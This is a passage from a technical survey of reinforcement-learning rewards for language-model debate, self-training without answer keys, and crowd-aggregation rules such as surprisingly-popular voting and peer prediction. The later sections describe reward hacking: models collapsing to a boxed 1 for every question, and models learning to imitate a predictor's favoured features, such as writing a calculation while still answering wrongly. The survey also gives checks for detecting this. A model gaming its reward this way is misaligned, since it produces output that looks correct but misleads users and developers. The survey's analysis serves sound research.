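| Qwen3-8B, told firmly to keep its answer | 59.5 | 81.1 | 70.3 | |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy only | 51.7 | 85.1 | 68.4 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B, ruling required but unpaid | 83.2 | 65.9 | 74.6 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, refusal penalty raised to 2 | 84.1 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 0.81 |
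| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8 | 93.2 | 59.0 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2 9B, accuracy only | 22.3 | 94.6 | 58.4 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.4 | 63.0 | 76.2 | 0.86 |

By this measure, Gemma improved by 17.2 points and Qwen by 5.1 (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 7.7). On nine public benchmarks with two outside challengers, the improvement was 9 to 16 points across the two models. There, Abbasloo and Cheng also biased the untrained models' final answers until they switched as rarely as the trained ones. The trained models still scored 7 to 18 points higher, so they had learned which answers to keep as well as to keep more of them. (For Qwen, the researchers had to add stronger biases than they had planned.)

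The 0.4 points for a correct ruling are the scheme's most direct reward for judging a disagreement, but they hardly improved the judging. Compared with a version that required a ruling without rewarding it, the full reward made Qwen hold more and yield less, and the mean didn't rise. Raising the penalty for refusal moved the balance back. These weights therefore mostly determine how readily the model gives up its answer, and the best setting depends on the challenger. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers were usually right, untrained Gemma ended at 76.3 percent and trained Gemma at 72.3.

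### What the ablations show

In a second set of comparisons, Qwen3-8B responded to challenges it had generated itself. Surrenders in the table are the percentage of all questions on which the model abandoned a correct first answer. SCoRe, a method by Kumar and colleagues, trains a model to correct its own answer in a second attempt, without a challenge.

| What the reward paid for | Surrenders | Final accuracy |
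|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| A single answer | 13.9 | 61.7 |
| The first answer, although the whole exchange took place | 14.0 | 61.8 |
| The answer after a second look, without a challenge | 15.0 | 60.7 |
| SCoRe | 12.2 | 64.9 |
| Both answers, with a ruling required but unpaid | 2.9 | 70.5 |
| Both answers and the ruling | 1.0 | 73.5 |

Running the exchange during training didn't help on its own. Surrenders became rare only when the reward depended on the model's answer after a challenge. The last step, rewarding the ruling, added 3 points of accuracy, but on a test where keeping the original answer is usually right.

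Abbasloo and Cheng also compared seven versions of the reward, with one training run for each. Final accuracy ranged from 59.9 to 72.2 percent, while first-answer accuracy stayed between 68.2 and 71.0 percent. The full reward without any ruling came last, which is hard to explain because a simpler reward for two right answers, also without a ruling, reached 68.2 percent. A ruling therefore isn't necessary for an improvement, but one run per version isn't enough to tell how the other terms interact.

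Another ablation varied the challenges used in training. With the normal training, Qwen's average accuracy on the nine public benchmarks after facing its own challenge rose from 50.0 to 55.9 percent. When the training challenges were replaced with a fixed passage that complained about a lack of rigour but named no error, accuracy rose to 52.7 percent, so nearly half of the gain came from practice at facing an objection, regardless of its content. The fixed passage also never proposed an answer, so the model did not have to judge one during this training. Training with challenges from the larger Qwen3-14B raised accuracy to 55.1 percent, so a stronger opponent brought no advantage.

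Accuracy before and after the challenge on these benchmarks puts the gains in proportion:

| Model and training | First answer | After its own challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy only | 54.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, accuracy only | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 36.9 | 37.8 |

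The training stopped challenges from making the model's answers worse, but challenges still hardly improved them. A Gemma model trained only for accuracy does just as well when nobody challenges its answers.

The effect extends beyond these two models. Final accuracy rose for four others, by 2.3 to 15.1 points, and Qwen3-8B still reached 72.0 percent on the 327 questions after three rounds of challenge. Abbasloo and Cheng didn't test a panel. In Shu's debates, most correct minorities gave in, so a higher holding rate should preserve more of them. But members of a wrong majority would also hold more firmly and be harder for a correct dissenter to convince.

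### Crediting a critic for doing better than the others

*MADA-RL* divides the work between two roles. Three small models, the generators, answer a mathematics question. Three critics then read the question with all three answers, and each writes a new one. All six are versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A critic's score is

$$A = 2\,(c - g) + \ell,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if not, $g$ is the share of generators that were right, and $\ell$ is a small adjustment of at most half a point that favours short right answers. Without that adjustment, the scores are:

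| Generators right | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | +2 | 0 |
| One of three | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| Two of three | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| All three | 0 | −2 |

A right critic scores 2 points more than a wrong one in every row, even though the formula appears to give the largest reward for correcting an error that every generator made. The share $g$ is fixed before the critic writes anything, and in the standard theory of this kind of training, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the output changes how noisy the learning is but not its average direction. So in theory the critic learns to be right, with no extra incentive to be right where the generators failed.

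The measured effect fits this reading. The new score raised accuracy by only 0.8 points, which is within the noise. *MADA-RL* also cites the rate at which critics corrected the generators' consensus, 19.6 percent of questions compared with 18.5 percent for the untrained model. However, Open-RS2, another version of the same model that was not trained as a critic, reached 19.3 percent and was less accurate overall than the untrained model. The rate also leaves out correct answers that the critics changed to wrong ones.

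The scheme leaves a loophole that AggLM shares. A critic can ignore the three answers, solve the problem again and collect the full score.

### Paying for each change from wrong to right

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, leave the debating models unchanged and train a small network that controls what they read. Before each new round, the network decides for every model whether to pass on its own previous response and those of the two others. It earns a reward for each decision, depending on what happened to the reader's answer:

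| Reader's answer | Response passed on | Response withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Stays right | +1 | +1 |
| Changes from right to wrong | −2 | |
| Changes from wrong to right | +2 | |
| Stays wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All values are 1.5 times as large for the second set of decisions, which is closer to the final result.

This reward comes closest to reinforcing informative disagreement directly, and it penalises harmful influence as heavily as it rewards helpful influence. The network earns more by keeping an answer right both times (1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points) than by making it wrong early and correcting it later (−2 + 3 = 1 point). The second strategy would earn more only if the later values were more than three times the earlier ones.

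More seriously, the reward credits a message for any improvement that follows it, but the reader might have corrected its answer on a second attempt without the message. The labels for helpful dissent have the same problem. The network also receives 2 points for correcting the third model's answer when the other two are already right, although this leaves the majority answer unchanged.

The evidence that the detailed reward helps is weak. On 100 hard mathematics problems, it led to 65.2 percent accuracy, compared with 64.3 percent for a version that gave only +1 or −1. Each version's results varied by about 3 points between runs.

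### Self-debate training

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model on conflicts between its own answers. They have the model answer each question eight times and keep only the questions that get both right and wrong answers. They then show the model two of its solutions in random order, one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and the model writes several new responses. Each response from either stage earns +1 if its final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

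The random order prevents the model from simply choosing the first solution, and the prompt contains no vote counts to follow. Liu and colleagues also tried random pairs, some with matching answers, but pairs with conflicting answers worked better for the two larger models and equally well for the smallest.

They tested the trained model in panels of five copies. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests. Ordinary training used the same algorithm without the second stage.

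| Model | Training | Majority vote before debate | After one round of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Ordinary | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Self-debate | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Ordinary | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Self-debate | 56.7 | 61.6 |

For the largest model, the effect of debate changed from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 4.9. This is better evidence that a model can respond usefully to disagreement than Self-Disagreement's scores on public benchmarks, which barely changed, although the two projects used different models and tests.

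Part of the improvement may come from training on more text. For the two larger models, self-debate training adds eight responses to the eight that ordinary training generates for each question, which roughly doubles the text used per step. The largest model's single-answer accuracy without debate also rose, from 52.7 to 56.3 percent. A fair control would give ordinary training the same number of responses.

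The reward depends on whether the model answers correctly after reading conflicting solutions, not on whether it uses the conflict. The model gets the same reward for a right answer whether it finds the flaw in one solution, guesses based on which looks more polished, or solves the problem again. It also has no answer of its own at that stage, so the reward can't be different for giving up a right answer than for failing to correct a wrong one. The published accuracies don't show how often a correct minority kept its answer through the debate or persuaded the others, but one could count this from the panel's answers before and after each round.

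## Rewarding a model when there is no answer key

The rewards in the last section all compare a model's answers with an answer key. Without a key, the usual substitute is the model's own majority answer. Training on it can raise accuracy a great deal at first, but accuracy often collapses as training continues.

### Majority-vote reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on the same questions they were tested on, but without the answers. Each update has four steps:

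1. The model answers a question 64 times, with random sampling.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Of the 64 responses, 32 go into training. Each earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise.
4. Group-relative scoring turns the rewards into an update. The updated model casts the votes the next time the question comes up.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of single answers before and after training. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and all the other tests are in mathematics.

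| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

A model can become more accurate than its initial majority vote, because the labels improve as the model does. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's single answers on AMC scored more than 20 points above the untrained model's majority vote. On MATH-500, the 7B model came close to the accuracy it reached when trained on the same questions with the answer key.

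Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 percent of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2 percent of the easiest problems, averaging 624 tokens per response. A model that does worse on easier problems may be failing to finish or to present its answer properly. Majority reward can correct that because an unfinished response rarely matches the label. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists other possible sources of such gains, including test questions that leaked into earlier training data.

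Zuo and colleagues also explain why training worked on AIME 2024, where the majority answer was initially right on only 37 percent of the questions. Even so, 92 percent of the rewards matched those the answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were so varied that when the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and correctly earned 0.

The 92 percent is only about five points better than giving every response a reward of 0. The model was right about 13 percent of the time, so all-zero rewards would have been about 87 percent accurate and taught it nothing. Which answers earn a 1 matters more than the overall accuracy. Suppose five of 32 responses share a wrong answer, three are right, and the other 24 are all wrong in different ways. Then 75 percent of the rewards are correct, but the shared wrong answer scores +2.32 and the right one scores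 −0.43, the same as the other 24 wrong answers. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of error in a training run on MATH-500. About 94 percent of the rewards were correct both early and late in training, but by the end, 82 percent of the incorrect rewards went to wrong answers.

### How training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied majority reward to larger training sets and tested the models on separate questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy roughly doubled on each of three training sets. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the accuracy that training with the answer key eventually reached, and then fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few random words and a boxed 1.

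The reward jumped as accuracy fell because a model gets full reward whenever all its answers to a question match, and the simplest way to achieve that is to give the same answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes the same failure in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, about what a model would score by answering 1 to every question. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model's reasoning was still correct, but it put 0 in the answer box.

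Collapse seems to be common but not inevitable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics remained stable under majority reward, among the combinations of model and subject it tested with long training. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards that a model derives from its own outputs in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* Accuracy rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. They attribute this to sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. An answer that starts with 60 percent of the votes moves towards 100 percent, whether it is right or wrong.

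Small training sets appear less likely to cause collapse. Shafayat and colleagues also trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and saw no collapse. They suspect that the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time, so all rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. With thousands of fresh questions, training keeps pushing the model's answers towards agreement. Small sets also prevented collapse in experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues, even when every initial majority answer was wrong.

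However, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a counterexample. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025, nearly all its majority answers were wrong. The share of responses that gave the most common answer approached 100 percent, and accuracy fell to zero. Training on a small set of questions therefore does not guarantee that a model will avoid this collapse if it can hardly solve any of them.

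### Attempts to prevent collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies. The first stops training when accuracy peaks on a small labelled set, and 1 percent of DAPO was enough to find the peak. The other two need no labels. One takes the majority answers from the untrained model once and keeps them fixed, which made training more stable at similar accuracy. The other trains only on the third of the questions with the clearest majorities, which prevented collapse for three passes through the data.

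Several methods from 2026 change how much a vote counts. Group-relative scoring reinforces rare rewarded answers most, so it reinforces the leading answer more when fewer responses agree on it. Each response with that answer scores +2 at a vote share of 20 percent and +0.5 at 80 percent. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore gives a positive reward only if the leading answer has a large share and a clear lead. *Two is better than one* (2026) uses vote share itself as one of several rewards, so minority answers also receive some reward. With only two different answers, this reward alone would produce the same scores as rewarding only the majority answer. A three-to-two split gives rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, which group-relative scoring converts to the same scores as rewards of 1 and 0.

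*Don't Peek at the Answer* trains the model only on the text before its final answer, so the reward can't directly strengthen a habit of writing 1. With this change, accuracy stayed close to that of training with an answer key.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that refinements of the vote still leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers. Outside evidence can break that dependence. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the vote to propose an answer but reward it only if a check in the proof language Lean succeeds. If the check is inconclusive, the majority answer gets no positive reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to votes that pass a check with a tool.

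A few known answers can also help. *TraPO* (2025) combines questions that have known answers with questions where agreement determines the reward. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies which questions are worth labelling. Its best-performing strategy uses the true answers to choose the questions, so it shows what could be achieved with labels but can't be used in practice.

### Peer-Predictive Self-Training

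The methods so far mostly rely on repeated runs of one model, but *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains three small models from different companies together. The models answer each question in sequence, and each reads the earlier responses. The last response, $y_N$, serves as the combined answer.

For each earlier response $y_i$ to a question $x$, the researchers measure how much it helps the model that wrote it to predict the combined answer:

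$$r_i = \log p_i(y_N \mid x, y_i) - \log p_i(y_N \mid x).$$

This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is positive if the response makes the combined answer more likely. It determines a weight for the update:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r_i/3}}.$$

A response with $r_i = 3$ gets a weight of 0.27, one with $r_i = 0$ gets 0.5, and one with $r_i = -3$ gets 0.73. Each earlier model trains on its own response with that weight, and only the last model trains on the combined answer.

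Feng and colleagues intend models that disagree with the group to change more. The published formula, however, trains an earlier model to repeat its own response, and gives the largest weights to the responses that fit the combined answer least. It therefore reinforces disagreement whether or not the disagreeing response is right. Suppose that in the coat example C correctly gives the original price, 100 euros, but the last model wrongly gives 96, the price after both changes. C's response probably makes 96 less likely, so it gets a large weight, and training strengthens the right answer. If the last model gives 100 instead, a response that supports 96 gets the large weight.

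Accuracy nevertheless rose. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three models. The comparison method trains a model on a response chosen at random from those that give the most common answer.

| Test | Before | Training on majority answers | Peer-Predictive Self-Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (systems of equations) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| MATH-500, integer answers | 26.0 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
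| MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 64.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The gains of 2.2 to 4.3 points are consistent across models, though a single model's results varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. The gains most likely come from training the last model on the combined answer, since the order changes with every pass and the models take turns being last. Giving every response the same weight would test whether the weights contribute anything.

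The gains levelled off within five passes, and no model collapsed. This is only weak evidence that collapse won't happen, because five passes over at most 500 MATH problems amount to at most 2,500 questions, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model had trained on at least 6,400 before its accuracy began to fall. Feng and colleagues' mathematical model of the training can't predict whether collapse will happen, because its equations don't allow the models or the combined answer to get worse.

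Internal Coherence Maximization, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), looks for agreement among one model's labels for many different questions. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels everything. The method then divides the data into parts and relabels each part with a copy of the model trained on the others. A program removes contradictions, such as labels that accept both 96 and 100 euros for the coat, and the cycle repeats. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this and related methods have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. But if a model believes that a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut always cancel, its wrong labels for all such questions will support one another. (The next section covers rewards for truthful answers that rely on how well models predict each other.)

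### A learned predictor as the reward

Rewarding a model for matching the majority answer rewards it even when the majority is wrong. A predictor trained on disagreements with known answers, like those described earlier, could distinguish some wrong majorities from right ones. After training, one would freeze the predictor and reward each answer to a new question with the predicted probability that it is right. Nobody appears to have published exactly this method.

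TRUER comes closest. Shen and colleagues train a small language model, the rectifier, on questions with known answers. It reads a question and one solution and writes a short justification and a score from 0 to 9. Let $p$ be the score divided by 9, and let $c$ be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. The rectifier's own reward is

$$R = 1 - 2(p - c)^2,$$

minus a small penalty if the justification contradicts the score. A score of 7 earns 0.90 if the solution is right and −0.21 if it is wrong. Training gives extra weight to wrong majorities and correct minorities. On one set of responses, it raised the accuracy of the rectifier's judgements from 71.9 to 86.5 percent and cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 52.1 to 18.4 percent.

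The researchers then freeze the rectifier and use it on questions without an answer key. If the most common answer scores at least 5, it becomes the label. If it scores lower, the second most common answer gets the same check. If that fails too, every response earns 0. On 92,160 responses from one training run, this method reduced wrong rewards from 5,100 to 3,365. The number of wrong answers rewarded fell by 73 percent, but more right answers went unrewarded.

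TRUER beat majority reward for all seven pairs of model and test, including two pairs that the researchers tried with two rectifiers each. When Qwen3-1.7B trained with a rectifier of its own size, it scored 1.0 points higher on AMC and 1.3 points higher on AIME 2024 than with majority reward. With a 4-billion-parameter rectifier, the gains were 3.3 and 4.6 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having a stronger model check the answers, rather than from what the rectifier learned about disagreement.

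TRUER also differs from the proposal in two ways. Its rectifier takes a single solution as input, so it has no information about the vote margin or where the solutions' reasoning diverged. Its threshold then converts the rectifier's score to a yes or a no, so a barely accepted answer gets the same reward as a certain one. Other projects use a classifier's probabilities directly as rewards, but for different purposes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to judge whether a response meets stated criteria, with a classifier trained on 450 responses. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses them to reward a model for writing useful practice tasks.

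### What happens to the probabilities in training

Suppose a model answers a question five times and splits three to two. A predictor gives the majority answer a 35 percent chance of being right and the minority answer 55 percent, leaving a 10 percent chance that both are wrong. The mean reward is (3 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.098. The table compares this case with other rewards. In each cell, the first number is for a majority answer and the second for a minority answer.

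| Source of the reward | Rewards | Group-relative score | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 and 0 | +0.82 and −1.22 | +0.40 and −0.60 |
| Predictor | 0.35 and 0.55 | −0.82 and +1.22 | −0.08 and +0.12 |
| Predictor, almost undecided | 0.44 and 0.46 | −0.82 and +1.22 | −0.008 and +0.012 |
| Predictor, nearly certain | 0.05 and 0.95 | −0.82 and +1.22 | −0.36 and +0.54 |

The predictor reverses the sign, so training now strengthens the minority answer. But dividing by the standard deviation keeps only which of the two probabilities is higher (see the first section).

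This makes a poorly calibrated predictor dangerous. Minority Sentinel's gate overestimated the dissenters' chances, and a reward has no threshold to offset that. If the gate gives a dissenter a 55 percent chance of being right when the true chance is 30 percent, training pushes the model at full strength away from an answer that is probably right.

Subtracting the mean without dividing keeps the size of the gap, as the last column shows. Shafayat and colleagues trained with an algorithm of this kind, which compares each reward with the average of the others. Even then, probabilities of 0.05 and 0.25 have the same effect as 0.35 and 0.55, although in the first case both answers are probably wrong. Skipping questions on which no answer is likely to be right would avoid this problem. *SpeCal* (2026) adjusts scores that seem unreliable and leaves the reward unchanged, an approach that might also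 work with a predictor.

### How a model could learn to imitate the features

A predictor of this kind bases the reward only on a response's features, so two responses with the same features get the same reward even if only one is right. The model therefore can't learn the difference between them from this training. It learns to produce the features that get higher rewards.

In the invented collection from the first section, dissenters who calculated were right 60 percent of the time, but those models got no extra reward for showing a calculation. A model trained on this predictor might learn to write "1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96" and then answer 96 euros anyway. The predictor would still assign a high probability because the response contains a calculation, but the 60 percent figure would no longer hold.

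Some features are easy for a model to imitate, such as sounding confident, adding new details, or keeping its answer through every round of a debate. Rewarding vote share is especially risky because it brings back the pressure to agree that makes majority reward collapse. A feature from a frozen outside model, such as whether that model reaches the same answer by itself, is harder to fake.

A model can still learn what a predictor favours when the predictor is frozen. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* also computes its classifier's inputs with a frozen copy of the model. This prevents the model in training from raising its reward by changing its own internal states, but it can still change the text. Measuring the predictor's errors once isn't enough either. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects rewards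 for a checker's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, but both rates would shift as the model learned to imitate the features the predictor favours.

Researchers can test the reward before training starts by taking responses with right answers, changing only the final answer to a wrong one, and scoring them again. If the predicted probabilities hardly fall, a model can earn the reward without being right.

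During training, the clearest evidence comes from labelled questions that neither the model nor the predictor has trained on:

| Measurement at each checkpoint | The model is learning | The model is imitating features |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted probability and actual accuracy | Both rise | Only the prediction rises |
| Accuracy of responses that have a favoured feature | Steady or rising | Falls as the feature spreads |
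| Predictor's AUROC on the model's current answers | Roughly steady | Falls towards 0.5 |

Two warning signs of collapse can be measured without an answer key. The first is the share of different questions that receive the same answer, which approached 100 percent when Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed. The second is a sudden increase in the distance between the model's token probabilities and those of the starting model, which Shafayat and colleagues saw just as accuracy began to fall. Agreement among the model's answers to the same question is much less useful, because it rises whether the model is learning or collapsing.

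The labelled set can be small if it only has to catch a collapse. One percent of DAPO is about 174 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points for an accuracy near 50 percent. Slow imitation might lower accuracy by less than that between checkpoints, so detecting it takes more questions or several responses to each. If the predicted and actual figures diverge, the predictor needs new labels from the current model before training continues.

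## Finding a correct minority without an answer key

A learned predictor still needs labelled questions. Some methods can favour an outvoted answer without labels, but each relies on an assumption about how the answers were produced.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more common than the group predicted.

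One of their questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people know Philadelphia as a large historic city and answer yes. According to RetailWire, McCoy said that only a third of a group of MIT students got it right. Prelec and colleagues' model of the question has two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 in 21 people would answer yes. In the actual world, two thirds do. Everyone knows both figures but not which world is real, and everyone starts with a 7/12 probability that Philadelphia is the capital. The rule then works as follows:

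1. People who think yes treat their own belief as evidence. By Bayes' rule, they are 2/3 confident, so they expect a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 86 percent.
2. People who think no are 5/6 confident in that answer. They expect a yes share of 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 71 percent.
3. The average prediction is 2/3 × 86 + 1/3 × 71 = 81 percent yes and 19 percent no.
4. The actual vote is 67 percent yes and 33 percent no. "No" beats its prediction, so the rule selects it.

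Each prediction is a weighted average of the vote shares in the two worlds, while the actual vote matches only one of them. If an answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false, the true answer gets more votes than predicted.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. In the model for a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), the votes and confidences are exactly the same:

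| Question | Actual yes share | Confidence of yes and no voters | Predicted yes share | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 67% | 2/3 and 5/6 | 81% | No |
| Columbia | 67% | 2/3 and 5/6 | 42% | Yes |

No rule that uses only votes and confidences can get both questions right.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 percent for capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted that others would split almost evenly, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon says that if people know nothing about others' views and guess 50:50, the rule just returns the majority answer.

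Small panels are a bigger problem for language models. In a two-to-one split, the dissenter's answer wins whenever the average predicted share for it is below one third. If all three models in the coat example expect most others to answer 96 euros, the rule selects C's correct answer of 100, but it would also select 98 if C had made a division error. In a large crowd, the rule is less likely to select such an error because one person's mistake hardly changes the vote.

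Questions with many possible answers also require more predictions. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out that applying the rule directly to a ranking of $m$ items requires a prediction for each of the $m!$ possible orders, which is 120 predictions for five items. *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) credits later work by Prelec and McCoy with extending the approach to any number of possible answers.

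### Optimal Weight and Inverse Surprising Popularity

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses many past questions to estimate how often one model gives each answer, given another model's answer. This requires neither an answer key nor asking the models for predictions.

Their Optimal Weight method gives each model a vote that depends on its accuracy $x_i$ and the number of possible answers $K$:

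$$w_i = \log\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

With two possible answers, a model that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 70 percent of the time has a weight of 0.85, so the better model outvotes two of the weaker ones. With four possible answers, the weights are 3.30 and 1.95, and two weaker models that agree outvote the better one, because two models rarely pick the same wrong answer by chance. Ai and colleagues prove that no rule is more accurate on average if the models are independent given the right answer, meaning one model's mistake makes another's no more likely.

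The accuracies themselves can come from how often the models agree. With two possible answers and independent errors, the agreement rate $g_{ij}$ of two models satisfies

$$(2x_i-1)(2x_j-1) = 2g_{ij}-1.$$

If one model is right 90 percent of the time and two others are right 70 percent of the time, the best model agrees with each of the others on 66 percent of the questions, while those two agree with each other on 58 percent. These three agreement rates are enough to recover all three accuracies, provided the models are better than chance. One version of Optimal Weight, OW-L, fits accuracies to the agreement rates. Another, OW-I, uses the answers selected by a second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, as a provisional answer key.

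Inverse Surprising Popularity also compares actual votes with expected votes, but it calculates the expected votes as if every other model had given a different answer. For $N$ models with answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the expected number of votes for answer $s$ is

$$E(s) = \frac{1}{(N-1)(K-1)}\,\sum_{i}\,\sum_{j\neq i}\,\sum_{b\neq a_j} P(A_i=s\mid A_j=b),$$

where $A_i$ is model $i$'s answer to a randomly chosen question. If $V(s)$ is the number of votes that $s$ actually gets, the method selects the answer with the largest $V(s)-E(s)$. Suppose two models are always right, two guess between two answers, and the vote is two to two. The original rule expects 2.33 votes for the right answer, because the two good models always agree. The right answer gets only 2, so the rule rejects it. The inverse rule expects 1.67 votes and selects it. In effect, the original rule discounts agreement between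 models that usually agree, whereas the inverse rule counts it in their favour.

In a simulation with two possible answers and four models that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time, the original rule was right 79.9 percent of the time, majority voting 85.1 percent and the inverse rule 90.5 percent. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four real models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. The UltraFeedback task is to pick the better of two replies, and the ARMMAN task, named after a maternal health charity, is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone information programme.

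| Dataset | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| MMLU | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
| ARMMAN | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.3 |

On the two tasks with two possible answers, these gains almost certainly come from breaking ties rather than overturning majorities. If every pair of models agrees more than half the time, the inverse rule can't reverse a three-to-one vote, because the expected count for the answer with three votes is at most 2.5. Optimal Weight reverses such a vote only if one model outweighs the other three combined, but GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B were almost equally accurate. That leaves two-to-two ties, which majority voting breaks at random in Ai and colleagues' simulations.

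Panels that mix stronger and weaker models offer more opportunities to overrule a majority rather than break a tie. Across 16 such panels, the methods improved on majority voting by 0.5 to 14.2 points, but Ai and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from overruling majorities and how much from breaking ties.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it in four steps:

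1. Several models, the participants, answer a question and write out their reasoning.
2. Another model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how probable participant $t$'s response is.
3. The expert reads participant $s$'s response and estimates the probability of $t$'s response again.
4. Participant $s$ earns the change in log probability, averaged over all $n$ participants and $m$ experts:

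$$S_s = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\bigr].$$

If reading $s$'s response raises the probability of $t$'s from 0.02 to 0.08, $s$ earns log 4, or 1.39. If the probability falls to 0.01, $s$ loses 0.69. (Peer-Predictive Self-Training uses a similar quantity, but each model computes it for its own response.)

A correct minority can win because someone who understands a problem can often predict the usual mistake. In Qiu and colleagues' slides, a circle of radius 1 rolls around a circle of radius 3. Most people say the small circle turns three times, the ratio of the radii. The right answer is four, because going around the large circle adds one turn. A response that explains this also helps an expert predict the answer "three", but a response that only divides the radii doesn't help the expert predict "four".

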